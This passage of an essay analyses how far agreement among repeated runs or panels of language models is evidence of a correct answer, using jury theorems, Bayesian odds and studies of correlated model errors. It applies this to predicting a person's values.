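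ρ̂ = [average of k_q(k_q − 1) / (K(K − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)].

Dividing the variance of the shares k_q / K by p̂(1 − p̂) is simpler but overstates the correlation, because the shares vary by chance even if p_q is the same on every question. On average it gives ρ + (1 − ρ) / K, so with ten runs per question, a model with uncorrelated runs would appear to have a correlation of 0.1.

A rougher check is to count the questions that every run gets right and those that every run gets wrong, then compare these counts with what independent runs would produce. The table shows this comparison for the two invented classes of questions from earlier.

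| 1,000 questions, five runs on each | All five right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, p = 0.62 | 92 | 8 |
| Class (a): p_q = 0.8 on 70%, 0.2 on 30% | 229 | 99 |
| Class (b): p_q = 0.9 on 45%, 0.4 on 55% | 271 | 43 |

Both classes have far more unanimous questions than independence predicts. Class (b) has fewer unanimous errors than class (a), but a majority vote over many runs is wrong much more often in class (b). Five runs are rarely all wrong on a question that is only slightly misleading, so counting unanimous errors misses most of the questions on which voting does the greatest harm. Finding them requires many runs per question. If p_q is 0.4, a majority of five runs is still right 32 percent of the time, and the question can easily be mistaken for one that the model handles well.

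The same method works for a panel of different models, using one answer from each model instead of repeated runs. Researchers also count how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure is useful only for questions with three or more options, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

Value questions rarely have known answers, so researchers can usually measure how often runs agree but not how often they are right. On a yes-or-no question, two runs agree with probability p_q² + (1 − p_q)², which is 0.68 whether p_q is 0.8 or 0.2. Two runs would therefore agree 68 percent of the time in class (a), where a large majority is wrong on 30 percent of questions. They would agree just as often for a model with p_q = 0.8 on every question, whose majority would almost always be right. A high rate of agreement may mean that the questions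 are easy or that the runs share an error.

Even an answer key does not always show whether models agree because they are right or because they share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 missed 160 of them. On one question every model chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. The paper points out that models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. A researcher who suspects a mistake in a science exam can check the science, but there is nothing comparable to check if 100 runs agree about Anna and her brother disagrees.

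### Repeated runs of one model

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples one model several times and returns its most common answer. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) reports gains of up to 18 percentage points from the method on reasoning tests. Later researchers have concentrated on the errors that remain after voting.

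In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. For each question, they compared 15 randomly sampled answers with the answer the model gave when random sampling was switched off. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. On a set of science questions, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, which a vote had some chance of correcting, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

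A common test for unreliable answers treats an answer as doubtful if repeated samples differ in meaning. This test also fails on self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 88 percent of the time when the errors varied between samples, but only 46 percent of the time when they were self-consistent, slightly worse than chance.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses the largest set of repeated samples, 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students drew 50 answers per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and on a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

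On the science questions, GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but their most common answer was no more accurate. On average, 89 percent of GPT-4.1's samples gave the most common answer, compared with 82 percent for mini. That answer was right on 48 percent of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 52 percent for mini. On about three quarters of the questions, at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 samples agreed, and the answer they agreed on was wrong 48 percent of the time. Still, in all twelve combinations of model, prompting style and test, questions with more agreement were more likely to have a correct majority, although the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59.

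Each student had written their own prompt, and many of these errors appeared across the different prompts. On 28 percent of the science questions, every student who tried GPT-4.1 got a batch in which at least 80 percent of the samples agreed and at most 30 percent were right. Only two or three students tried a typical question, and Ding found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or wrongly marked, so the true rate of such errors is probably lower.

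Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 science questions and sampled the models again. GPT-4.1 mini's majority chose the same content in every order on only 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did so on 56 percent. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whichever answer was there. If all 101 runs on Anna's question list "sell" first and "keep" second, part of their agreement may also come from that order.

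Zhang and colleagues traced nearly all the agreement behind wrong majorities in models with public weights to fixed preferences for certain answers. They also measured how much of the agreement such preferences explain for GPT-4.1. For each question, they estimated the preferences from every batch of samples except the one they were testing, then simulated independent draws from those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on the science questions and 59 to 78 percent on the mathematics questions.

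The GPT-4.1 samples came from the 53 students, whose different prompts may explain the remaining agreement. In terms of de Finetti's theorem, a new prompt can change the coin's bias, so batches from different students would be tosses of different coins. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from batch to batch, the simulation accounted for all the remaining agreement. But the other models' batches all came from a single fixed procedure, so the difference between GPT-4.1 and the other models might instead come from the models themselves.

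Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models each answer all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 64 times, and compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a vote among all 64. Voting lowered accuracy on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66 percent for Llama-3-8B, but overall accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

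As in class (a), the gains on some questions outweighed the losses on others, but a different set of questions could easily change that balance. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to test predictions made in advance, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8 percent with or without voting. Both models were weak, and Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing among four options.

A more capable model gave a similar result on questions about video clips. Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview three times on 172 questions. The majority answer was right 77.4 percent of the time, while the individual runs averaged 78.3 percent. The gap is only one or two questions, so it is weak evidence that voting lowered accuracy.

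On a larger set of 1,001 questions in the same study, the three runs gave differing answers to 20.7 percent of them, and each run was right about two thirds of the time. For exchangeable runs with accuracy p and pairwise correlation ρ, the chance that three runs include both right and wrong answers is 3p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Independent runs would therefore have mixed results on about 67 percent of the questions. The observed share is at most 20.7 percent, because runs that give the same answer are all right or all wrong, so ρ must be at least 0.69. With a correlation that high, the effective number of votes stays below 1.5 however many runs one adds.

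This may overstate the correlation between ordinary runs, because Saluru had switched off random sampling, which would probably make the answers vary more. Saluru attributed the remaining variation to the way Google's software processes video. Repeated runs can evidently differ even without random sampling, at least on commercial services.

### Whether reasoning makes runs less alike

Each run in a value extrapolation reasons at length before it answers, which could give the runs more chances to diverge or to notice a mistake that a quick answer would contain.

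Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked two Qwen3 models for an immediate answer to each question and then for a fully reasoned one. When the immediate answer was wrong, the reasoned answer repeated the error in 26 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. Some repetition would occur by chance, since a model that is still wrong has only a few wrong options. But the researchers also stopped the smaller model partway through its reasoning to get a provisional answer. When this differed from the final answer, they asked the model to choose between them. It chose the final answer more than 95 percent of the time. On questions about short narratives, it never chose the provisional answer when only that answer was right.

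In value extrapolation, a run might be asked to check its own reflection. A model that prefers whatever it concluded last may approve of any reflection, much as someone converted by hypnosis would approve of the hypnosis.

With more than two options, voting also depends on how the errors are distributed. Let κ be the share of a model's wrong answers to a question that fall on its most popular wrong option. Shen and Yao define the truth margin as

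Δ = p_q − κ(1 − p_q).

The margin Δ is the expected vote share of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. If a model is right 40 percent of the time on a question with four options and its errors are spread evenly, κ is 1/3 and Δ is 0.20, so a large vote picks the right answer. If 80 percent of its errors instead fall on one option, Δ is −0.08 and a large vote picks that option. Drawing more samples changes neither p_q nor κ. On a yes-or-no question κ is always 1, so Δ is positive exactly when p_q exceeds 1/2, which is Condorcet's condition.

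Reasoning seems to raise κ. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning stage using the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode, on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. In all ten combinations of model and test, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on the GPQA science questions, the chance rose from 65 to 77 percent. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

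Reasoning also lowered the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right, from 37 percent to 14 percent. This approximates the share of questions with p_q below 1/2, although eight samples measure p_q only roughly.

The two effects roughly cancelled. On the main mathematics test, a vote among eight samples cut the error rate by about a quarter compared with a single sample, for models that reasoned and models that did not. Althoubi had expected the concentration of errors to make voting less useful but found no reliable sign that it did. None of 280 combinations of model, test and method for giving more weight to confident answers did better than a plain majority, after correction for the number of comparisons.

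Anna's question has two options, so her runs' wrong answers coincide whether or not the model reasons. For her, the important result is the fall from 37 to 14 percent. If reasoning reduced the share of misleading value questions by as much, it would raise the ceiling on a majority's accuracy. It is much less clear that reasoning would do this, because developers can reward correct answers in mathematics during training but have no answer key for what people would want on reflection.

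### Errors that different models share

An operator who worries about one model's biases might put Anna's question to models from several companies. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using the published answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. One collection of answers, from the company Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, from Stanford's HELM project, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. Ding made the same measurement for GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 science questions.

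| Models compared | Both wrong: same answer | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: 349 models, Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues: 71 models, HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Ding: GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
| Ding: GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |
| Ding: GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% |

Kim and colleagues calculated the chance rate by assuming that models choose at random among the wrong options when they err. Ding accounted for each model's tendency to choose certain letters, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 could still be a coincidence because it is based on only 12 questions.

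Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. This is a problem for an operator, who would naturally pick the most accurate models for a panel. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the HELM questions that both got wrong.

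The study that comes closest to a question of judgment asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the pairs themselves and measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a researcher rated a candidate too harshly, every model would seem to have rated that candidate too generously, even if the models' own errors were unrelated. Scoring models against one person's account of Anna's values would have the same problem.

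*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine models were right on 290 items, compared with about 29 expected if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51, compared with fewer than one expected. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91 percent of the time.

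Models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different companies, with average correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. Reasoning helped the Qwen models on mathematics and science, so its effect seems to depend on the kind of question. Value extrapolation may be more like judging what a sentence implies than like solving an equation.

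The answer key in that study was the majority judgment of 100 people. On three such sets of sentences, the nine models had an effective number of votes between 2.2 and 2.5, while a simulated panel of ten of the people had between 4.0 and 5.8. This comparison favors the people, because the majority of the 100 is right by definition. A model that correctly disagreed with that majority would be marked wrong. The study therefore measures how far the models depart together from popular judgment, which helps in predicting people's judgments but is much less informative about moral truth.

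Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged other systems' answers, which makes the ten votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models. They also found that errors shared by most of the panel affect its verdicts differently from errors shared by a small group, as in Kaniovski's examples.

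A majority can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, though an operator without an answer key would not know which model that was. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the models collectively know the answers, since 15 independent guesses among four options would include the right one about 98.7 percent of the time.

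Some results favor mixed panels. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The figures in the table are much higher because they cover only questions on which both models failed, while Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among independently trained models sometimes picks better answers than a model trained to check reasoning step by step. In the paper's theory, the decisive condition is that the models' errors are unrelated.

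### Evidence closer to value extrapolation

Exams test short answers to factual questions. A few studies are closer to value extrapolation, either because their questions have no agreed answer or because the models produce long discussions of values.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) gave models survey questions that human security experts had answered, and ran each model repeatedly. The models' answers differed systematically from the experts', by more than random variation between runs could explain. The gap looked small under a measure of overall similarity, but larger under one that heavily penalises errors about uncommon answers. Anna may be one of the people with an uncommon answer, so a model that matches the general pattern of opinion could still be wrong about her on every run.

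People who simulate societies with language models face a similar problem. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 characters from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each character had a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B played the characters in about 4,000 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, the model summarized how the conversation might have affected the character's values, and later conversations took that summary into account.

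Between 2 and 7 percent of the characters drifted away from their values over repeated conversations. The larger problem was that about half of them failed to express their assigned values at the start. For some models, removing details such as age and religion made the characters more faithful, perhaps because the model had been relying on stereotypes about such people. Many characters with moderate views also ended up with traditional, survival-oriented ones.

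If a model did this to Anna, her runs would begin with the wrong person. They might agree closely, and low drift would then keep them in agreement about someone else. But the conversations lasted about 15 turns and were meant for arguing about a topic, so drift might be greater over three simulated months of study.

The clearest example of long runs ending in the same place comes from conversations unrelated to Anna's kind of question. Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with no assigned task, and described the results in the model's system card (May 2025), a document on its testing and behaviour. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence. Many then moved on to gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had not trained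 the model to behave this way.

Shared weights are a simpler explanation for the similar endings than dozens of separate reflections finding the same insight, but the conversations contain no test that could tell the two apart. The result also suggests that longer extrapolation will not necessarily make runs more varied, because small random differences early in a conversation can fade if the model tends strongly to steer towards certain subjects. It is unclear how far this applies when a prompt gives the model a definite person and question, because the copies of Claude had neither.

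The mathematics of repeated sampling applies to value questions as well as exam questions, but the rates measured on exam questions do not carry over. Exam writers choose questions for their difficulty, so the 48 percent error rate for GPT-4.1's strongest majorities could be far too high for everyday value questions. It could also be too low for value questions where training has made the model strongly favor one answer.

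The figures for different models are just as uncertain. Companies might give their models different values, which would make a mixed panel more useful for Anna than for an exam. Or they might train their models to be cautious and agreeable in the same way, as eight models' similar answers to classic moral dilemmas suggest. The studies of exam errors don't establish which is true.

An experiment on value extrapolation itself would settle more. No one appears to have run a full extrapolation of a person's values many times and published how often the runs reached the same conclusion, let alone how those conclusions compared with the ones the person later reached. So there is no published estimate of the share of value questions on which most runs would be wrong.

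## How much to believe an observed majority

Suppose the operator has run the extrapolation 11 times, and all 11 runs answered that Anna would want the fund to sell its arms shares. Condorcet's theorem gives the probability, before the votes are counted, that the majority will be right, which is useful for deciding how large a jury should be. The operator already has the votes and needs the probability that this majority is right, given those votes. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) distinguishes the two probabilities.

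### From a vote to a probability

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer is right after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong.

Suppose the operator starts out thinking "sell" and "keep" equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then h runs answer "sell" and k runs answer "keep". If the runs are independent, and each is right with probability p whichever answer is correct, these votes have probability p^h (1 − p)^k if "sell" is correct and (1 − p)^h p^k if "keep" is. Dividing the first by the second gives

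odds that "sell" is correct = (p / (1 − p))^(h − k).

The probability that the majority is right depends only on its margin, h − k, because each vote for "keep" cancels one for "sell". With p = 0.62, each extra vote of margin multiplies the odds by 1.63. A vote of 6 to 5 gives the same probability as a single run, 0.62, and a vote of 11 to 0 gives odds of about 218 to 1, or a probability of 0.995.

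List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. Under the formula, the nearly tied jury is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 votes and the unanimous jury's is 12. But if each of 1,000 independent voters were right with probability 0.62, they would split about 620 to 380. A vote of 507 to 493 would be a sign that the assumptions were wrong, and the formula cannot account for this because it takes p as known.

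The starting odds need not be even. If tests had shown that only one in ten people with descriptions like Anna's come to want the sale, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and an 11–0 vote of independent runs would raise the probability to 0.96.

In the earlier case, the model answers "sell" for everybody and is right 80 percent of the time, because 80 percent of volunteers end up wanting to sell. A single run would have answered "sell" whatever Anna was like, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that she will want to sell stays at 0.80. An operator could easily count the same information twice by treating the model's 80 percent accuracy as a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. Multiplying that by the prior odds of 4 to 1 would give a probability of 0.94.

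That model is an extreme case of what List calls a failure of symmetrical competence, in which the chance of being right depends on which answer is correct. A milder case is a model that leans towards "no", like most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested. Suppose it answers "yes" 55 percent of the time when "yes" is correct, and "no" 75 percent of the time when "no" is correct. Each "yes" vote multiplies the odds on "yes" by 0.55 / 0.25 = 2.2, and each "no" vote multiplies them by 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. If the runs vote 6 to 5 for "no", together they multiply the odds on "yes" by 2.2^5 × 0.6^6, or about 2.4, so the votes are evidence for "yes" even though most of them are "no".

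### The same votes from one model

Runs of one model share its competence on the question, p_q, and the operator does not know what that is. In class (a) from the earlier example, p_q is 0.8 on 70 percent of questions and 0.2 on the rest. Starting again from even odds, let m be the margin for "sell". The chance that "sell" is the model's modal answer is

T = 4^m / (4^m + 1),

where 4 is 0.8 / 0.2. The modal answer is correct on 70 percent of the questions, so

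probability that "sell" is correct = 0.7 × T + 0.3 × (1 − T).

T cannot exceed 1 and the probability that the majority is right cannot exceed 0.70, however large the margin. The table compares this probability with those for independent runs and for class (b), where p_q is 0.9 on 45 percent of questions and 0.4 on the other 55 percent.

| Vote among 11 runs | Independent runs, p = 0.62 | Class (a) | Class (b) |
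|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 7–4 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 8–3 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 9–2 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10–1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 11–0 | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

In class (a), an 8-to-3 vote already supports a credence of 0.70 in the majority answer. A unanimous vote adds almost nothing, because 8 to 3 is enough to identify the modal answer.

In class (b), a unanimous vote is almost as convincing as it would be from independent runs, but after a vote of 8 to 3 the majority's answer is more likely wrong than right. This is because the model leans strongly towards the right answer on the questions it understands and only slightly towards the wrong one on the others. An operator who knew this and had hundreds of runs could accept the majority's answer when the split was near 90 to 10, take the minority's answer when it was near 60 to 40, and almost never be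 wrong. No such rule exists for class (a), because the split is near 80 to 20 whether the model is right or wrong.

Both cases follow from one formula. If a share s of a very large batch gives the majority answer, either p_q is s and the majority is right, or p_q is 1 − s and it is wrong. So

probability that the majority is right = f(s) / (f(s) + f(1 − s)),

where f(x) is how common a competence of x is among yes-or-no questions of this class. The formula assumes even starting odds and symmetrical competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition of tendency to competence requires f(s) to be at least as large as f(1 − s) for every s above 1/2. When it holds, a large majority is never evidence against its own answer.

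An operator can estimate this probability without knowing f by taking questions with known answers, selecting those on which the runs agreed about as much as they did on Anna's, and counting how often the majority was right. In Ding's data, for example, GPT-4.1's strongest majorities on hard science questions were right only 52 percent of the time.

Without test data, one could try to estimate the model's competence from the vote itself. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009) do this for juries in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, reasoning that a close vote suggests a hard case and a unanimous vote an easy one. They start by treating every competence between 1/2 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the vote. The probability that the majority is right is then 0.9995 for a unanimous jury of ten, but only 0.884 for a jury of 100 that votes 56 to 44, although the larger jury has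 the larger margin. If the margin stays fixed while the jury grows, the probability falls towards 1/2.

This ranking of the two juries is more sensible than the result of List's formula, but it assumes that competence is never below 1/2. For runs of one model, that means assuming that no question is misleading. If the operator instead treated every p_q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, f(s) and f(1 − s) would always be equal, so even a unanimous vote would leave the probability at 1/2. The operator cannot tell from the vote which starting assumption to use. Romeijn and Atkinson add that unanimity in a small jury might come from groupthink, and suggest giving more weight to competences near 1/2 to allow for it.

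### When unanimity is a warning

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that a large unanimous vote can be less convincing than a smaller unanimous one when there is a small chance that something has gone wrong with the whole procedure.

One of their examples is a police line-up. Experiments suggest that a witness picks out the culprit 52 percent of the time if he is there, and they assume that a witness picks an innocent suspect about 13 percent of the time. They also suppose that one line-up in a hundred is biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick him 90 percent of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, three witnesses who all pick the suspect make him about 94 percent likely to be guilty. Additional unanimous witnesses lower that probability. Twenty witnesses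 this unreliable would hardly ever agree at a fair line-up, so their agreement suggests a biased one. Under these assumptions, the probability of guilt never reaches 95 percent, however many witnesses agree.

The same can happen with runs. Suppose that each run is right with probability 0.9, and that there is a 1 percent chance of a hidden fault that makes every run answer A. The fault might be a bug in the software that reads the answers, or an instruction left in the prompt by mistake. If A and B start out equally likely, and all n runs answer A, then

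probability that A is correct = (0.99 × 0.9^n + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.9^n + 0.99 × 0.1^n + 0.02).

| Runs, all answering A | Probability that A is correct | Chance that the fault occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.985 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 5% |
| 30 | 0.84 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.60 | 80% |

Unanimity is most convincing at three runs. Up to then, the main worry is that the runs are wrong by chance, and each additional run makes that less likely. By 50 runs, the chance that sound runs would all correctly answer A is only about 0.5 percent, which is less than the 1 percent chance of the fault. The fault is then the more likely explanation, and a faulty batch contains no information about which answer is correct.

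A single dissenting run would rule out a fault that makes every run answer A, so if 29 of 30 runs answer A, A is almost certainly correct. Real faults seldom determine every answer. If the fault made each run answer A 99 percent of the time, the probability that A is correct would still be higher after a vote of 29 to 1 (0.98) than after a vote of 30 to 0 (0.87).

The pattern depends on how often sound runs err. If they were right 99.9 percent of the time on this question, 50 of them would usually agree, and the probability would stay near 0.99. The pattern also depends on the fault producing A whatever the truth is. If the fault instead made each run's answer a coin toss, 50 identical answers would be strong evidence that it had not occurred. The first answer of A would rule out a fault that always produced B. Gunn and colleagues also consider a fault that is more common when one answer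 is true. In their example, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, and some pots contain an additive that makes nearly every test read "Britain". If 80 percent of the pots with the additive are British, the probability that the pot is British settles at 0.8 as tests reading "Britain" accumulate.

They apply the argument to an old rule of Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges of a court voted to condemn him. In their model the rule makes convictions more reliable, but they note that the exact figures are doubtful because the judges talked to one another. Their example from cryptography is closer to repeated runs of a program. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 repetitions should reduce the error rate to at most 2^−128. But over a month there is a chance of about 2.6 ×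 10^−13 that a memory error will alter the program so that it accepts every number. That chance is more than 2^80 times larger than the intended error rate, and repeating the test does not reduce it.

For language models, the 0.9 in the worked example may be too low. Madur's five models seldom changed their verdicts on moral scenarios when asked again. When a model is that consistent, unanimity is expected and gives little evidence about faults. Ding found that majorities were more often correct when agreement was higher, which is some evidence that credibility does not fall at high levels of agreement. But this finding comes from a few hundred exam questions and one family of models, and it would not reveal a fault that occurs once in a hundred prompts.

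### Whether dependent believers count

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. One way is to count how many other experts support each side, but Goldman doubts that numbers alone are a good guide. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them make his opinion no more credible. Likewise, hearing a rumor from four people adds little if they all heard it from the same source.

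The argument has a simple formal version. Let X be the event that the guru believes a claim H, and Y the event that a follower believes it too. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

If the follower always copies the guru, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and the follower's vote adds no evidence. The second bracket exceeds 1 only if the follower is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

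In runs of one model, the modal answer corresponds to the guru's opinion in Goldman's example. In class (a), each run gives the modal answer with probability 0.8 whether or not that answer is correct, so the second bracket is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. Unlike someone who has already heard the guru, the operator has to infer the modal answer from the runs, so the early runs still provide evidence. After one run for "sell", the probability that "sell" is correct is 0.62. A second run that agrees raises it to 0.68, and a third to 0.69.

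*Belief dependence* (Zach Barnett, 2019) argues that the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether one should have expected it. If an observer could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief counts only as much as one thinker's belief. With random sampling switched off and nothing else varying, a second run of a model is certain to match the first, so it adds no evidence. With sampling on, two runs in class (a) agree 68 percent of the time, so their agreement is only partly predictable and the second run adds a little evidence.

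Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but objects to Goldman's reasoning. He argues that Goldman's principle that dependent opinions add nothing is not true in general, and that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, because people choose their gurus. If a hundred sensible people have each checked a guru's record and decided to trust him, their trust is evidence that he is reliable, even if they now repeat everything he says.

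Coady's objection does not help the operator much, because a run does not choose the weights that produce it. If a hundred pension funds had each tested several models and picked this one, their choices would be evidence for it. But that evidence would be the same whether the operator ran the model once or a thousand times.

Jennifer Lackey gave a different reply to Goldman in 2013. She argued that a person's agreement with a source can add evidence even if their belief came entirely from that source, as long as they can watch for signs that the source is mistaken and would have stopped believing it if those signs had appeared. This could apply to copies of a model if some runs read another run's reasoning and judged it. Suppose a reviewing run endorses a correct draft 90 percent of the time and a mistaken one 60 percent of the time. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that the draft is correct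 by 1.5, which raises a 0.62 chance of being right to 0.71.

Whether runs can review like this needs testing, and there is some reason to doubt it. The small model that Shen and Yao tested nearly always preferred its own final answer to a provisional one. Approval from a reviewer that approves nearly everything has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Ten approvals would also not multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, because the reviewers share weights and would tend to miss the same mistake.

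These disagreements are partly about what "independent" should mean. Uppsala University's *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a plan for a research project on agreement, suggests that people's beliefs are independent to the extent that the same doubts about reliability do not apply to all of them. Every doubt about one run of a model applies to its other runs too, except the doubt that an unlucky draw produced the answer.

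The Uppsala plan also gives an example that applies to the runs. Someone studies weather data and concludes, with a certain confidence, that next year will be rainy. An expert then confirms that the data justify exactly that confidence. This supports the person's reasoning, but it is no reason to think rain is more likely. Similarly, a second run that agrees with the first can make the operator more confident that the description of Anna supports "sell", but it provides no new information about Anna.

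### What disagreement shows

A divided vote might look like a reason to distrust the majority, but good advisers often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel of independent, equally competent advisers will look split to the person who consults it. They count a panel as visibly split if each side has at least two votes. For n advisers who are each right with probability p, the chance of this is

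1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1) × [np + 1 − p] − p^(n − 1) × [n(1 − p) + p].

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink towards zero as n grows, so a large enough panel will almost always look split unless its members are always right. With p = 0.9 and 20 advisers, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, but the user still sees a split 61 percent of the time.

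When p is above 1/2, the chance of a visible split and the chance of a correct majority both approach 1 as the number of advisers n grows. The chance of no visible split shrinks roughly like p^n, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (4p(1 − p))^(n/2). These rates are equal when p = 4(1 − p), which means p = 0.8. At that accuracy or higher, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below it, a split eventually becomes more likely, starting at 14 advisers if p = 0.7 and at 6 if p = 0.6.

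A split vote is not by itself a sign of failure, but the margin matters. For 14 independent advisers with p = 0.7, the majority is right 94 percent of the time overall and 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A user can therefore reasonably trust a narrow majority less.

For repeated runs of one model on one question, the formula holds exactly, with p_q in place of p. It gives the same result for p_q = 0.8 and p_q = 0.2, so the operator can't tell from a split whether the question is misleading. In class (a), 11 runs look split on 68 percent of the questions the model usually gets right and on 68 percent of those it usually gets wrong.

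Splits are more useful for checking independence. If the runs in class (a) were independent with p = 0.62, 11 of them would look split 96 percent of the time. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortfall from the expected number of splits a dissent deficit. An operator can count splits without an answer key, but needs questions with known answers to estimate p and work out how many splits to expect. A model with p_q = 0.8 on every question would split just as often as the one in class (a), so a shortfall may mean only that the questions are easier than the operator assumed. Some kinds of dependence also make splits more common. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of four positively correlated advisers that splits 40 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for independent advisers of the same accuracy.

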